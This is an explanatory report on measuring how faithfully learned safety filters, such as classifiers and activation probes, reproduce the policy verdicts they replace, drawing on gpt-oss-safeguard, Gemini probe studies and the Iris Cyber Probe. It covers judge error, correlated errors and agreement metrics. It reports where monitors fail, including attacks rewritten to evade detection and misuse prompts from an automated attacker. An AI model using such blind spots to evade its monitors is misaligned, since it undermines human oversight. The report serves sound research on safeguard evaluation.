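# How Closely a Learned Safety Filter Must Match the Policy It Replaces

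## What a learned safety filter replaces and why

A learned safety filter is a trained model that passes or blocks the inputs, outputs or actions of a larger system. Online platforms run such filters on posts, and AI companies run them on conversations with their chatbots. The filter nearly always replaces something slower or more expensive that could have made the same decision, such as moderators applying a written policy, a large language model given that policy, or a person who approves each action by hand. In this report, "the authority" means that original decision-maker. Whoever installs the filter relies on it to match the authority's decisions at least nearly always, and someone eventually asks for evidence that it does.

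### One message, two routes

OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) contains a sample spam policy of about a page that sorts messages into four grades, from SP0 (allowed) to SP4 (malicious). Rule SP4.a covers phishing and gives the example "Your account is locked. Enter your password here." The policy requires a verdict of "invalid" and further review for any SP4 message.

Suppose a platform that has adopted the policy receives that message. One option is to send both the policy and the message to a reasoning model, which is a language model that writes out intermediate steps before it answers. The model works through the definitions, matches the request for a password to SP4.a, and returns the verdict, along with the rule number and a sentence of justification if the platform wants them.

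On the other route, the message goes to a small classifier. Months earlier, people working from the same policy labelled several thousand messages as spam or not spam, and training adjusted the classifier's internal numbers until it gave high scores to the spam and low scores to the rest. The filter blocks any item that scores above a threshold, which the platform has set at 0.5. If the phishing message scores 0.97, the filter blocks it.

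Both routes reach the same decision, but the second does not use the text of SP4.a. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) says that in the conventional method the classifier "never actually sees the safety policy". It has to infer the policy from differences between the two sets of labelled examples. For this message, the difference might be the word "password" next to an imperative, or some pattern nobody would think to name. If the examples included many fake bank notices but very few messages posing as a colleague, the classifier has little evidence for recognising the second kind, although the rule covers both equally well. Inspecting how the classifier works therefore can't show how closely it agrees with the policy. The only way to find out is to compare their decisions item by item.

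The reasoning model can also adapt faster than the classifier when the rules change. Suppose the platform decides to allow unsolicited promotion of a user's own courses, which the sample policy forbids under SP2.a. Once an editor changes the policy text, the reasoning model can follow the new rule in its next verdict, but the classifier keeps blocking such posts until people relabel examples and retrain it.

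### gpt-oss-safeguard and Safety Reasoner

OpenAI turned the first route into a product with gpt-oss-safeguard, released in October 2025. It is a pair of reasoning models that anyone can download and run, and each takes a policy at run time and classifies content under it. The models are open versions of an internal tool, Safety Reasoner, which OpenAI trained by giving a model policy-labelling tasks and rewarding it for reproducing the correct judgments of human experts. Safety Reasoner is therefore a learned filter in relation to those experts, but it is also the standard for the smaller classifiers that OpenAI runs ahead of it.

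Those smaller classifiers are there because Safety Reasoner is too slow and costly to run on everything. In areas such as biology and self-harm, OpenAI first runs fast classifiers tuned for high recall, meaning that they catch nearly everything relevant but also raise many false alarms. Safety Reasoner then reviews what they flag. Sending an item from the filter to a stronger classifier or to the authority itself is called escalation. It makes a false alarm much less serious than a miss, because flagging a harmless item only adds one call to the reasoning model, while a harmful item that the small classifier lets through never reaches that model.

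OpenAI ran an internal test in which each item came with several policies at once, and a model scored only if its verdicts matched the reference labels under all of them. In *Performance and baseline evaluations* (2025), its report on the two open models, OpenAI gives scores of 46.3% for gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, 43.6% for gpt-oss-safeguard-20b and 52.2% for Safety Reasoner. The general-purpose gpt-5-thinking scored 43.2%, and gpt-oss-120b, from which OpenAI made gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, scored 32.5%. Accuracy on each policy is higher than these figures, because one wrong verdict fails the whole item. OpenAI does not give the number of policies per item, but if errors were independent, 46.3% overall would correspond to about 86% on each policy with five policies, or about 93% with ten. Even an error rate of 7% to 14% is high for a model whose verdicts might serve as the standard for another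 model.

OpenAI observed that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of high-quality labelled samples, without seeing the policy, can outperform gpt-oss-safeguard reasoning directly from it, though it gives no figures. A plausible explanation is that the labels show how experts decide cases the policy does not settle. With fewer labels, or in a field the labels do not cover, the model that reads the policy can do better. *SafePro* (2026), a benchmark of AI agents doing professional work, compared gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, using a policy written for the benchmark, with Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B, a guard model with a fixed policy. gpt-oss-safeguard-20b won by a large margin. But the much larger general-purpose models behind the agents, prompted to act as safety judges, were far more accurate at spotting unsafe instructions, which suggests that knowledge of the field matters as well as access to the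 rules.

### Cost, delay and volume

If the authority decides better, the obstacle to using it on everything is mostly money. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) points out that monitoring every interaction with a second language model as capable as the first could double the cost of running the service. Companies do accept large bills for this. OpenAI has spent up to 16% of total compute on safety reasoning in some of its launches, and its newer monitoring of its own riskiest research work adds about 20% to the compute cost of that work (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). Those are shares of enormous budgets, and the 16% already assumes that cheap classifiers screen the traffic first wherever OpenAI uses them.

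A filter that has to clear a reply before the user sees it also delays the reply by its own running time. OpenAI sometimes avoids this delay by running Safety Reasoner in parallel with the conversation, but the user may then see some unsafe content before the check finishes. Human review takes minutes or hours, and no company could employ enough reviewers to read every message on a service with a billion users.

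The substitute that needs the least computation is a probe, a small classifier that reads the activations of the model it guards. Activations are the numbers that model already computes as it processes a text, so the only added computation is the probe's own. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe with about 350,000 parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Microsoft's *gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* page lists 21 billion parameters for the smaller of OpenAI's two models, with 3.6 billion active at a time. That is roughly ten thousand times as many active parameters as the probe has, and the OpenAI model needs further computation to generate its reasoning text.

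Kramár and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, compared their selected probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small language model prompted to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The probe's weighted error on the test data was 2.64%, against 3.71% for the language model, and it cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run. The results varied widely by type of attack. Flash Lite missed 55% of the attacks placed inside very long prompts, while the probe missed 3%. Both missed about 42% of the attacks that another model had rewritten to evade detection. The larger Gemini 2.5 Flash had a lower average error than either, at 2.04%. When Kramár and colleagues let the probe decide the clear cases and sent the uncertain ones, about 8% of the total, to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the combined error fell below that of either alone, although the error bars are wide.

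*AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind and Anthropic have both since deployed this arrangement, with probes in front of language-model classifiers. Anthropic calls its version Constitutional Classifiers++.

### Two ways to disagree

The filter and the authority each pass or block a given item, so there are four possible outcomes. The table shows them with invented numbers for 100,000 messages, of which the authority would block 1,000.

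| | Filter passes | Filter blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Authority would pass | Agreement: 98,010 | False block: 990 |
| Authority would block | False pass: 50 | Agreement: 950 |

The base rate is the share of all items that the authority would block, in this case 1%. The miss rate is the share of those items that the filter passes, 50 out of 1,000 or 5%. The disagreement rate is the share of all items that the filter gets wrong in either direction, 1,040 out of 100,000 or 1.04%. All three depend on which messages were counted, so the same filter would produce a different table on another platform, or on this one during a phishing campaign.

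Raising the threshold moves items from the right-hand column to the left, so there are fewer false blocks and more false passes. The best threshold depends on how much harm each error does, and people building filters for similar purposes can reasonably choose different ones. Kramár and colleagues weighted false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks when they set theirs, because real attacks are rare and a service that keeps interrupting innocent users isn't very useful. A high-recall classifier that escalates items instead of blocking them can use a much lower threshold.

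### Fidelity and accuracy

"False" in that table means that the filter's decision differs from the authority's, even if the filter is right. Fidelity is the degree to which the filter's decisions match the authority's, while accuracy is the degree to which they match the truth, such as whether a message really is harmful. For example, OpenAI's sample spam policy allows vague claims of benefit such as "This tool changes lives." A filter that blocks that sentence loses fidelity and one that passes it does not, even if the sentence is spam and most readers would want it blocked.

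Fidelity is worth measuring partly because the authority's verdicts can be obtained, though this takes resources, while the truth about harm often cannot. Somebody has also usually accepted the authority already, such as a legal team that signed off on the policy or a regulator that approved the procedure. Showing that the filter matches the authority carries over at least part of that acceptance. The drawback is that the filter inherits the authority's mistakes, and measuring fidelity penalises it for correcting any of them. For example, Alfano and colleagues looked through passages that their probe had flagged and the labelling model had marked harmless. Many of those in otherwise harmful conversations appeared to contain real harm.

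A simple inequality connects the two quantities. Write $F$ for the filter's decision, $A$ for the authority's and $T$ for the correct one. If the filter is wrong about an item, then either it differs from the authority there or the authority is wrong too, so

$$P(F \neq T) \le P(F \neq A) + P(A \neq T).$$

Suppose the authority is wrong on 4% of items and the filter disagrees with it on 3%. The filter's error rate is then between 1% and 7%, and the disagreement rate alone doesn't determine where in that range it falls. It is 1% if every disagreement falls on one of the authority's mistakes, since with only two possible verdicts, disagreeing with a wrong verdict gives the right one.

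### Four kinds of authority

How hard it is to replace an authority with a learned filter depends on what the authority is. Often it is a group of experts applying a text, such as a content policy, who may disagree about the same item. It may also be a stronger model, such as Safety Reasoner or a large language model with a long prompt. Such a model can judge as many items as the budget allows, but it makes its own errors.

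Sometimes the authority is a person approving actions one at a time. In the auto mode of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, a classifier takes over most of those approvals. There may be no written rule in such a case, only what that user would have said, and users who approve things all day stop reading carefully. At the other extreme, the authority is an exact computation. In aircraft collision avoidance, for example, engineers have trained small neural networks to replace very large tables of precomputed advice. The table gives one definite answer for every entry, so the authority's decision is always clear.

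### From intention to filter

A content filter's decision is three steps removed from what the organisation intends, and each step can lose something. The organisation writes a policy, someone obtains the authority's decision on each item for training or testing (the reference verdict), and the filter then makes its own decision.

The first loss occurs when a team writes the policy. Even experienced teams often struggle to turn safety goals into precise rules, according to OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026), which can result in gaps in protection, inconsistent enforcement and overly broad filtering. In the sample spam policy, for example, one rule lowers the severity of an unclear case by one grade, and another puts anything involving fraud at SP4. Both rules apply to a message that might be fraud, and the policy does not specify which takes precedence,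 although the same OpenAI guide advises policy writers to do so.

Someone then has to apply the written policy to each item. Experts who do this get tired and disagree with one another. Increasingly, a judge does this work. A judge is a language model that applies the policy to an item to produce the reference verdict. *SafePyramid* (2026), a benchmark for this skill, tested 10 leading general-purpose models and 5 guard models that accept a custom policy. All were far from reliable, especially when one rule depended on another or the policy defined a new concept.

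Fidelity measures the last step, from reference verdict to filter. The filter was trained on a limited number of labelled examples, is much smaller than whatever produced the labels, and has a threshold set for a particular mix of traffic. By the same reasoning as in the inequality above, the total error rate is at most the sum of the error rates of the separate steps, provided they are all measured on the same distribution of items. A filter that disagrees with its judge on 1% of messages can still be far from what the organisation meant if the judge misapplies the policy on 10%. Training on that judge's labels can even teach the filter the judge's errors, which raises its measured fidelity.

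## Fixing the verdicts the filter is compared with

A policy written in prose can't be run like a program, so a person or a model has to produce the reference verdicts by checking each test item against the text. Every fidelity figure depends on these verdicts, so producing them a different way can change the figure for the same filter.

*Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) had three language models (Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) judge whether the same 5,000 responses complied with OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's published rules for how its models should behave. Each model was given the full text of the rules. Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48.1% of the responses as non-compliant or ambiguous, Gemini 36.5% and o3 35.5%. Any two of the judges agreed on only 68% to 77% of the responses. The researchers checked the disagreements and attributed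 most of them to different readings of the rules rather than carelessness. The prompts deliberately set one value against another, so the judges would probably disagree less on ordinary traffic.

### Panels, judges and graphs of questions

If the authority is a group of experts, the most direct method is to have several of them label each item independently and take the majority. This is also the most expensive method, and people don't always agree. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a benchmark of undesirable behaviour in chatbots, recruited annotators applying the same rubric agreed with one another on 88.9% of 90 comparisons and with a language-model judge on 86.7% of 180. With so few comparisons, the gap is too small to show that the people were more consistent.

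A single judge can label everything for a modest sum, and its verdicts can be fairly close to human ones. In *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026), one small model matched human labels on 92% and 93% of items in two datasets. A sensible compromise is to have a judge do most of the labelling and experts check the judge. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) describes how one platform does this. The model and its prompt must first reach a minimum quality on a set that policy experts have labelled. The platform then compares the model's results with the majority vote of three human reviewers, and uses the model only if the differences stay within a tolerance set for that policy. Experts refresh the labelled set periodically because the policy, the content and the model all change.

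Repeated judging, which means asking the same judge several times and taking the majority verdict, works well against random errors. If a judge gives the wrong verdict on an item 10% of the time, independently on each run, the majority of three runs is wrong only 2.8% of the time. Repetition does not correct mistakes that the judge makes every time. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (Weng, Feng and Xie, 2026) describes a case in which an AI agent correctly refused a clearly illegal request and the judge called its behaviour unsafe on every run. Taking the majority across different models has limited benefit. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026), the majority of 32 models beat the best single model on only one of three sets of language-inference questions.

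The remaining option is to break the policy into narrow questions and have the judge work through them in a fixed order. *SemTree* (Gao, Ding and Sun, 2026) does this with decision trees in which each question can be answered yes, no or unknown. On 8,276 test cases about whether a written rule applies to someone's situation, the method was right 67.7% of the time, against 68.2% when the same judge gave its verdict directly. The method didn't make the judge more accurate, but it made errors easier to find. One example rule bans advertising that promises increased height but exempts products concerning children's development. The judge passed a seaweed supplement because it had answered yes, with probability 0.51, to the question about children, although the listing didn't mention children. A reviewer could correct that answer and rerun the rule.

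A tree also has to suit the judge that answers its questions. A tree that Gao and colleagues had built for an old judge scored only 47.9% with a new one. The two judges used the possible answers very differently. On one question, over the same 5,243 cases, the old judge never answered "unknown", while the new one did so 1,244 times.

### The Iris Cyber Probe study

Alfano and colleagues at Reflection AI used a graph of questions to produce over a million labels for the Iris Cyber Probe. The probe reads the activations of Beam, the company's language model, at every token (a word or part of a word) and scores how likely the text is to be harmful cyber activity. The data are long records, called traces, of conversations in which an AI agent uses tools. They come from real deployments, vendors, and an automated attacker that the team built to coax models into misuse.

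A language model first divides each conversation into chunks for labelling, each containing one request, action or explanation. For each chunk, a judge then works through a fixed graph of questions about the cyber policy, using the conversation up to that point as context. When the judge is unsure of an answer, it moves to more specific questions or follows both branches. The chunk gets a label only if all the outcomes still reachable lead to the same label.

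For example, suppose the judge can't tell whether a network scan targets the user's own servers. If both possible answers lead to "harmless", the chunk is labelled harmless. If one leads to "harmful", the chunk stays unlabelled. It remains in the conversation as context but isn't counted in training or testing.

In matched experiments, probes trained on labels for individual chunks of a conversation were much better at locating harmful requests and replies, while probes trained on one label per conversation were slightly better at detecting whether a conversation contained any harm. Anyone setting reference verdicts therefore has to decide whether each verdict covers a chunk or a whole conversation, as well as choose the judge. If the filter should stop a harmful tool call but allow the refusal that follows, each needs its own verdict.

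The test set had 6,282 conversations, with 25,004 harmful and 91,585 harmless chunks. Alfano and colleagues set the threshold so that the probe would flag at most 5% of the benign traces in a separate validation set. The probe detected 93.1% of the harmful test chunks. Kimi K3, a large language model that read the text, detected 72.7% with its threshold set by the same rule.

The 5% refers to whole conversations. The probe flagged 10.8% of harmless chunks and Kimi K3 flagged 7.2%. Most of the twenty-point lead comes from finding where in a conversation the harm is. The two are nearly level at catching harmful conversations, with the probe catching 94.1% and Kimi K3 92.6% at similar false alarm rates.

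Some of that lead may also come from the labels. The same judge labelled the training and test data, so the probe could learn that judge's habits from a million examples, while Kimi K3 had a prompt containing the policy and one call per chunk. On CyberSecEval, a public set of short cyber requests whose labels did not come from that judge, the probe caught 78.7% of harmful requests and flagged 5.7% of benign ones, while Kimi K3 caught 75.5% and flagged 2.9%. Those requests look very different from long agent sessions, so the smaller gap can't be attributed to the labels alone.

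The unlabelled chunks are presumably among the hardest, so dropping them should inflate the probe's 93.1% detection rate. The effect is tiny here because only 99 of the 117,290 request and reply chunks in the test data lacked a label. Even if all 99 were harmful and the probe missed every one, the rate would fall only to about 92.7%. The effect can be much larger in other datasets. If 5% of the chunks here had been unlabelled, the rate could have been anywhere from 75% to 94%.

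But a low number of unlabelled chunks shows only that the judge was rarely unsure in a way that affected the outcome, and the two judges in *SemTree* differed greatly in how often they reported being unsure. Wrong labels are a larger worry here than missing ones. The probe flagged 21.0% of the chunks labelled harmless in harmful conversations but only 0.8% of those in wholly benign ones, which fits the team's impression that many of the former contained real harm. It flagged about 9,900 chunks that the judge had labelled harmless, a hundred times the number left unlabelled. If half of those 9,900 were in fact harmful, the share of harmless chunks flagged would fall from 10.8% to 5.7%.

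### What the judge's errors do to the measurement

Suppose the filter truly disagrees with the authority on a share $d$ of items, the judge disagrees with the authority on a share $e$, and the two kinds of error are independent. Since there are only two possible verdicts, filter and judge differ exactly when one of them departs from the authority and the other doesn't. The observed disagreement is therefore

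$$d(1-e) + e(1-d) = d + e - 2de.$$

With $d = 1\%$ and $e = 4\%$, this comes to 4.92%. A very good filter looks nearly five times worse than it is, even though it was right in about four out of five of the observed disagreements.

If $e$ is known, the formula can be turned round. Writing $o$ for the observed disagreement,

$$d = \frac{o - e}{1 - 2e}.$$

This recovers the 1%, but it is very sensitive to $e$. With the same 4.92% observed, a judge error of 3% would imply a true disagreement of 2.0%, and a judge error of 4.5% would imply 0.5%. At 5% the result is negative, so at least one assumption must be wrong. When the judge makes more errors than the filter, a small mistake in estimating the judge's error rate can therefore change the result by more than the true disagreement itself.

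Judges also tend to err more in one direction than the other. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) handles this by estimating separate error rates for correct and incorrect answers from human-labelled items. In its example, the judge rejects 10% of correct answers and accepts 30% of incorrect ones, so a system that was always wrong would score 30% and a perfect one 90%. These rates may differ between systems, and *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) advises against sharing them across models by default. For a filter, this probably means re-estimating them after substantial retraining, since the new version will make different mistakes.

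Without independence, the inequality that earlier linked fidelity to accuracy still gives a bound. With $F$, $J$ and $A$ for the verdicts of the filter, the judge and the authority, it becomes

$$P(F \neq A) \le P(F \neq J) + P(J \neq A).$$

In the example, the filter's disagreement with the policy is at most 4.92% + 4% = 8.92%. The bound holds however the errors are related, but it can't be lower than the judge's own error rate. To show disagreement under 1% this way, a team needs a judge that disagrees with the policy on fewer than 1% of items, and none of the judges described above comes close.

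### Measuring the authority's consistency with itself

Estimating $e$ takes expert labels, but some of the authority's unreliability can be detected without them. The simplest test is to present the same item twice, either by slipping already-judged items back into the human reviewers' queue some weeks later or by rerunning the identical prompt on a model judge.

Weng and colleagues measured how consistently judges of AI agents' behaviour repeat their verdicts at the setting meant to minimise randomness. Two runs gave different verdicts on 0.7% of items for Claude Haiku 4.5 and on 6.8% for GPT-5.4-mini. GPT-5.6-sol, a much stronger model, was about as inconsistent as GPT-5.4-mini, at 6.3%.

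These rates limit how high fidelity can go. If a judge gives its less usual verdict on an item with probability $m$, two runs differ with probability $2m(1-m)$, which lies between $m$ and $2m$. A rerun rate of 6.8% therefore means that a single run departs from the judge's usual verdict on between 3.4% and 6.8% of items. Even a filter that always reproduced the usual verdict would disagree with single runs that often. If the target is 2% disagreement, the team first has to take a majority over several runs, because the noise in single runs already exceeds the target.

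A harder test is to reword the policy without changing its meaning. Weng and colleagues had three people certify each rewrite as equivalent, then counted how many more verdicts changed than in plain reruns. Moving the exceptions from inside the clauses to a section at the front changed up to 9.1% more verdicts. GPT-5.6-sol showed no extra changes from equivalent rewrites. All the judges also responded to the policy's content, since replacing a strict version with a lenient one changed 32% to 71% of verdicts, nearly all from unsafe to safe. Ambiguous cases are heavily over-represented in part of the test data, so the rates are probably higher than on ordinary traffic. Still, 18% to 43% of the changes came from equivalent rewrites on clear cases, where the wording should have made no difference.

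Rewording a rule also gives a lower bound on the judge's error rate. If a judge gives different verdicts under two rules that mean the same thing, at least one verdict is wrong, so its average error rate over the two wordings is at least half the rate at which its verdicts differ. Han and Kim (2026), in *Same Rule, Different Verdicts*, tested six inexpensive models on rules for emotional-support conversations and found that verdicts changed in 11% to 15% of cases, so the average error rate was at least 5.5%. In one case, the rule, written in Korean, was that the counsellor "does not finish the final turn without summarizing". The judge correctly noted that the counsellor had summarised, but ruled that this broke the rule. A larger model, Claude Opus 5.5, made far fewer such reversals. Safety policies often use "unless" and "except", so the result probably matters for them too, though a language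 model drafted the test material and no person checked it before the experiment.

Consistency alone is weak evidence that a judge's verdicts are sound. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) compares six judges' assessments of the same answers in six languages. On questions in regulated fields such as finance, GPT-4o-Mini's safety verdicts matched across languages 100% of the time because it gave every answer the same verdict. Raw agreement can easily be high when nearly all items get the same verdict, so researchers also report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated most of those answers unsafe on the ground that a language model shouldn't give such advice at all. Rerunning the judge would not reveal that its verdicts rest on this interpretation of "safe".

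### Items on which experts split

For some items, the correct verdict isn't settled. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) distinguish three reasons annotators disagree. They studied 350 chatbot conversations that 123 people had each rated for safety, fitting a simple model to each person's labels to see what drove them. Some people misunderstood the task and marked a conversation unsafe because the user said something harmful, when they were supposed to rate the chatbot's reply. Better instructions should fix that. Others objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing, a case the policy didn't clearly cover. The third reason is that people hold different values. For example, Millennial raters were more likely than older ones to object when a chatbot answered a flat-earth claim with a friendly change of subject.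 More training for the raters won't resolve that disagreement, so someone with the authority has to decide whose view the policy adopts.

A majority vote turns three experts' verdicts into an ordinary label, but that label can be very unstable. If each expert has a 60% chance of blocking an item, two separate panels of three would reach opposite verdicts on it about 46% of the time, so no filter could reliably match the panel's verdict.

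Where the policy text is at fault, the best remedy is to rewrite it before labelling the test set. To find the faults, Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025), in *CoPE*, have a language model reword a policy without changing its meaning, then label the same content under both versions. People review only the items where the two labels differ and revise the policy accordingly. They repeat the cycle until agreement between the two sets of labels passes 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. This saves much expert time, but an item that gets the same wrong label under both wordings may never reach a reviewer.

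Other items lack the information needed for a verdict. *RuleSafe-VL* (2026) calls a case "underdetermined" if missing context could change the outcome, such as whether an image has a medical or educational purpose. If the filter has to give a verdict on such an item, whether it is right depends on chance.

It seems best to keep split and underdetermined items in the test set under a separate label, and to report the result with and without them. Suppose 400 of 10,000 items are split and the filter disagrees with the reference verdict on 96 of the other 9,600. Its disagreement is 1.0% on the settled items and between 0.96% and 4.96% on all 10,000, depending on how the split items would have been decided. A reader who sees only the 1.0% can't tell that the policy leaves 4% of the items open. The filter will still receive such items in use, and escalating them is often right.

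Some disputes over labels don't affect a filter that only passes or blocks. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) compared two models applying the moderation policy of the social network Bluesky. One often labelled adult content "sexual" where the other used "porn", which makes no difference if the platform blocks both. But the second model often classed posts as safe that the first had labelled "rude", and a filter can match only one of those verdicts.

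### Errors that the filter and the judge share

The formula $d + e - 2de$ assumed that the filter and the judge err independently. Let $s$ be the share of items on which both depart from the authority. Whatever the relation between their errors, the observed disagreement is

$$d + e - 2s,$$

because on those items the two wrong verdicts agree. Suppose filter and judge each depart from the policy on 4% of items. If their errors were independent, the comparison would show 7.68% disagreement. If three quarters of the errors fall on the same items, it shows 2%, half the filter's true rate. If all of them do, it shows perfect fidelity.

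We have good reason to expect $s$ to be large. A filter picks up mistakes from the judge's labels. The two may also have started from the same base model, in which case they share that model's misunderstandings, such as reading a slang term for a drug as harmless.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often models make the same mistakes on multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard with 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among the three wrong options. In a larger set of models, those that shared a developer or a base architecture made the same mistakes more often. When one model judged another, it overrated models weaker than itself, especially those from the same provider, because it marked their wrong answers as correct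 whenever it would have made the same mistake. A larger model could overrate a small, related filter for the same reason.

A judge from another company helps, but probably not enough. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different developers. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors between language models and a different kind of judge, built to answer fixed questions without generating text. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, all 32 models were wrong on 38, 8 and 4 items in the three datasets, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one. Some of this may reflect hard items or doubtful human labels rather than anything the models have in common, but the effect on measured fidelity is the same.

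The comparison does not reveal errors of this kind. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) points out that when models consistently make the same error, there is no contradiction to detect, and upper bounds on error derived from their agreement no longer hold. The bound in terms of $P(J \neq A)$ still holds, but only if that term is based on verdicts from people who apply the policy themselves.

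The experts should therefore see a random sample of the items on which filter and judge agree, as well as the disagreements, and they should label that sample without seeing either verdict. The visible problems are in the disagreements, but labelling only those can't reveal any part of $s$. For the Iris Cyber Probe, the experts would have to read chunks that the probe passed and the judge labelled harmless, as well as the flagged ones that the team inspected.

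## Choosing a measure of agreement

Once a team has settled the reference verdicts, it can sort the test items into four groups: items that the filter and the authority both block ($a$), false passes ($m$), false blocks ($b$) and items that both pass ($g$). Most measures of agreement combine these four counts. When violations are rare, different measures can rank the same filters in opposite orders.

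Suppose a platform has 1,000,000 items. The authority would block 1,000 of them (the violations) and pass the other 999,000 (the harmless items). The platform is choosing between three filters. An empty filter passes everything. A broad filter catches 900 violations but also blocks 9,990 harmless items, or 1% of them. A narrow filter catches 300 violations and blocks 100 harmless items.

| | Empty filter | Broad filter | Narrow filter |
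|---|---|---|---|
| False passes | 1,000 | 100 | 700 |
| False blocks | 0 | 9,990 | 100 |
| Raw agreement | 99.90% | 98.99% | 99.92% |
| Miss rate | 100% | 10% | 70% |
| False-block rate | 0% | 1% | 0.01% |
| Precision | undefined | 8.3% | 75% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0 | 0.15 | 0.43 |
| Weighted disagreement (a false pass counts 100 times) | 0.100 | 0.020 | 0.070 |

### Raw agreement, error rates and precision

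Raw agreement is the share of items on which the two verdicts match, $(a+g)/N$, where $N$ is the number of items, or one minus the disagreement rate. The empty filter scores higher than the broad one on this measure, even though it does nothing, because harmless items outnumber violations 999 to 1. Raw agreement is therefore nearly useless for deciding whether a filter catches rare violations. But the inequalities that link fidelity to accuracy use it, and it gives the number of decisions that would change if the filter replaced the policy.

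The miss rate, $m/(a+m)$, and the false-block rate, $b/(b+g)$, measure the two kinds of disagreement separately. Each is useless alone, since a filter can get a perfect miss rate by blocking everything and a perfect false-block rate by blocking nothing. Together they describe a filter well, and they stay the same if the platform starts to receive more violations of the same kinds. However, they make it easy to overlook volume. Here, a false-block rate of only 1% means the filter blocks eleven harmless items for every violation it catches.

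Precision, $a/(a+b)$, makes that visible. It is the share of blocked items that the authority would also have blocked, and for the broad filter it is only 8.3%. Anyone who has to staff an appeals desk or a review queue needs this number. It depends heavily on the base rate, though. Writing $\pi$ for the base rate, $r$ for the miss rate and $f$ for the false-block rate,

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi(1-r)}{\pi(1-r) + (1-\pi)f}.$$

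If violations made up 10% of items instead of 0.1%, the same broad filter would have a precision of 90.9%. Teams often add violations to a test set so that there are enough to count, but the precision measured on such a set doesn't apply to live traffic until they recalculate it for the live violation rate.

### Cohen's kappa

To make kappa's correction for chance, let $p_o$ be the observed agreement and $p_e$ the chance agreement, which is the probability that both block plus the probability that both pass if the two decided independently at their usual rates. Then

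$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

The broad filter blocks 1.089% of items and the authority blocks 0.1%, so

$$p_e = 0.01089 \times 0.001 + 0.98911 \times 0.999 \approx 0.98813,$$

and $\kappa = (0.98991 - 0.98813)/(1 - 0.98813) \approx 0.15$. For the empty filter, chance agreement is 99.9%, exactly what it achieves, so its kappa is 0.

That rightly puts the broad filter above the empty one. But kappa also gives the narrow filter 0.43, far above the broad one, although the narrow filter lets through 700 violations and the broad one 100. This happens because kappa gives a false pass and a false block the same weight, and the broad filter has many more disagreements in total. Kappa is suitable for comparing two annotators when neither is the standard and neither kind of disagreement is worse, which is seldom true of a safety filter.

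Kappa also changes with the base rate. On a test set with 10% violations, the broad filter's kappa is 0.89, which is excellent by most rules of thumb. On live traffic, the same filter's kappa is 0.15. Kappa is therefore very hard to interpret without the base rate.

### Weighting disagreements by severity

The remaining option is to state how bad each disagreement is and add up the harm:

$$D_w = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\,\mathbb{1}[F_i \neq A_i],$$

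where the indicator is 1 if filter and authority differ on item $i$ and 0 otherwise, and $w_i$ is the cost of differing on it. If a false block costs 1 and a false pass costs $c$, this is $(cm+b)/N$. With $c = 100$, the broad filter is best, the narrow one second and the empty one last, which is the order most people responsible for safety would choose.

The ranking depends on $c$. The broad filter ranks above the narrow one only if a false pass is more than about 16.5 times as bad as a false block. For a spam filter that silently deletes messages, the ratio may well be lower, and then the narrow filter is the better choice. If the filter escalates items instead of blocking them, a false block leads to one call to the authority, and the ratio could be in the thousands. $c$ can't be determined from the data, so someone has to choose it, preferably before seeing which filter it favours.

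It is also easy to choose the wrong weights by confusing rates with individual errors. Suppose the platform in the example weighted its false-block rate ten times as heavily as its miss rate, a ratio like the one Kramár and colleagues used for their probes. One false pass raises the miss rate 999 times as much as one false block raises the false-block rate, so each false pass would still count about 100 times as much as each false block.

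Weights can also make severe violations count more than minor ones. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 violations are severe and each count 20 times as much as a minor one. The broad filter misses 100 violations, so its plain miss rate is 10%. Its weighted miss rate is 5% if none of those 100 are severe and 54% if they include all 50 severe ones.

No single figure fully measures how closely a filter matches the policy it replaces, so I think it is most useful to publish the miss rate (overall and for severe violations), the false-block rate and the base rate.

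A reader can compute every other figure in the table from those. When two filters produce scores, the fairest comparison is to set their thresholds so that their false-block rates are equal, then compare their miss rates. Otherwise, the difference may come only from the choice of thresholds.

### Agreement of scores

An authority that is itself a model often produces a score as well as a verdict, so a team can compare scores directly. Rank correlation measures whether the two put items in the same order. In Spearman's version, without ties,

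$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{N(N^2-1)},$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between item $i$'s positions in the two orderings. The threshold plays no part. If every filter score is exactly half the authority's, $\rho$ is a perfect 1, yet with a threshold of 0.5 the filter passes everything. That is harmless if the team has still to set the threshold, and misleading if it has already done so.

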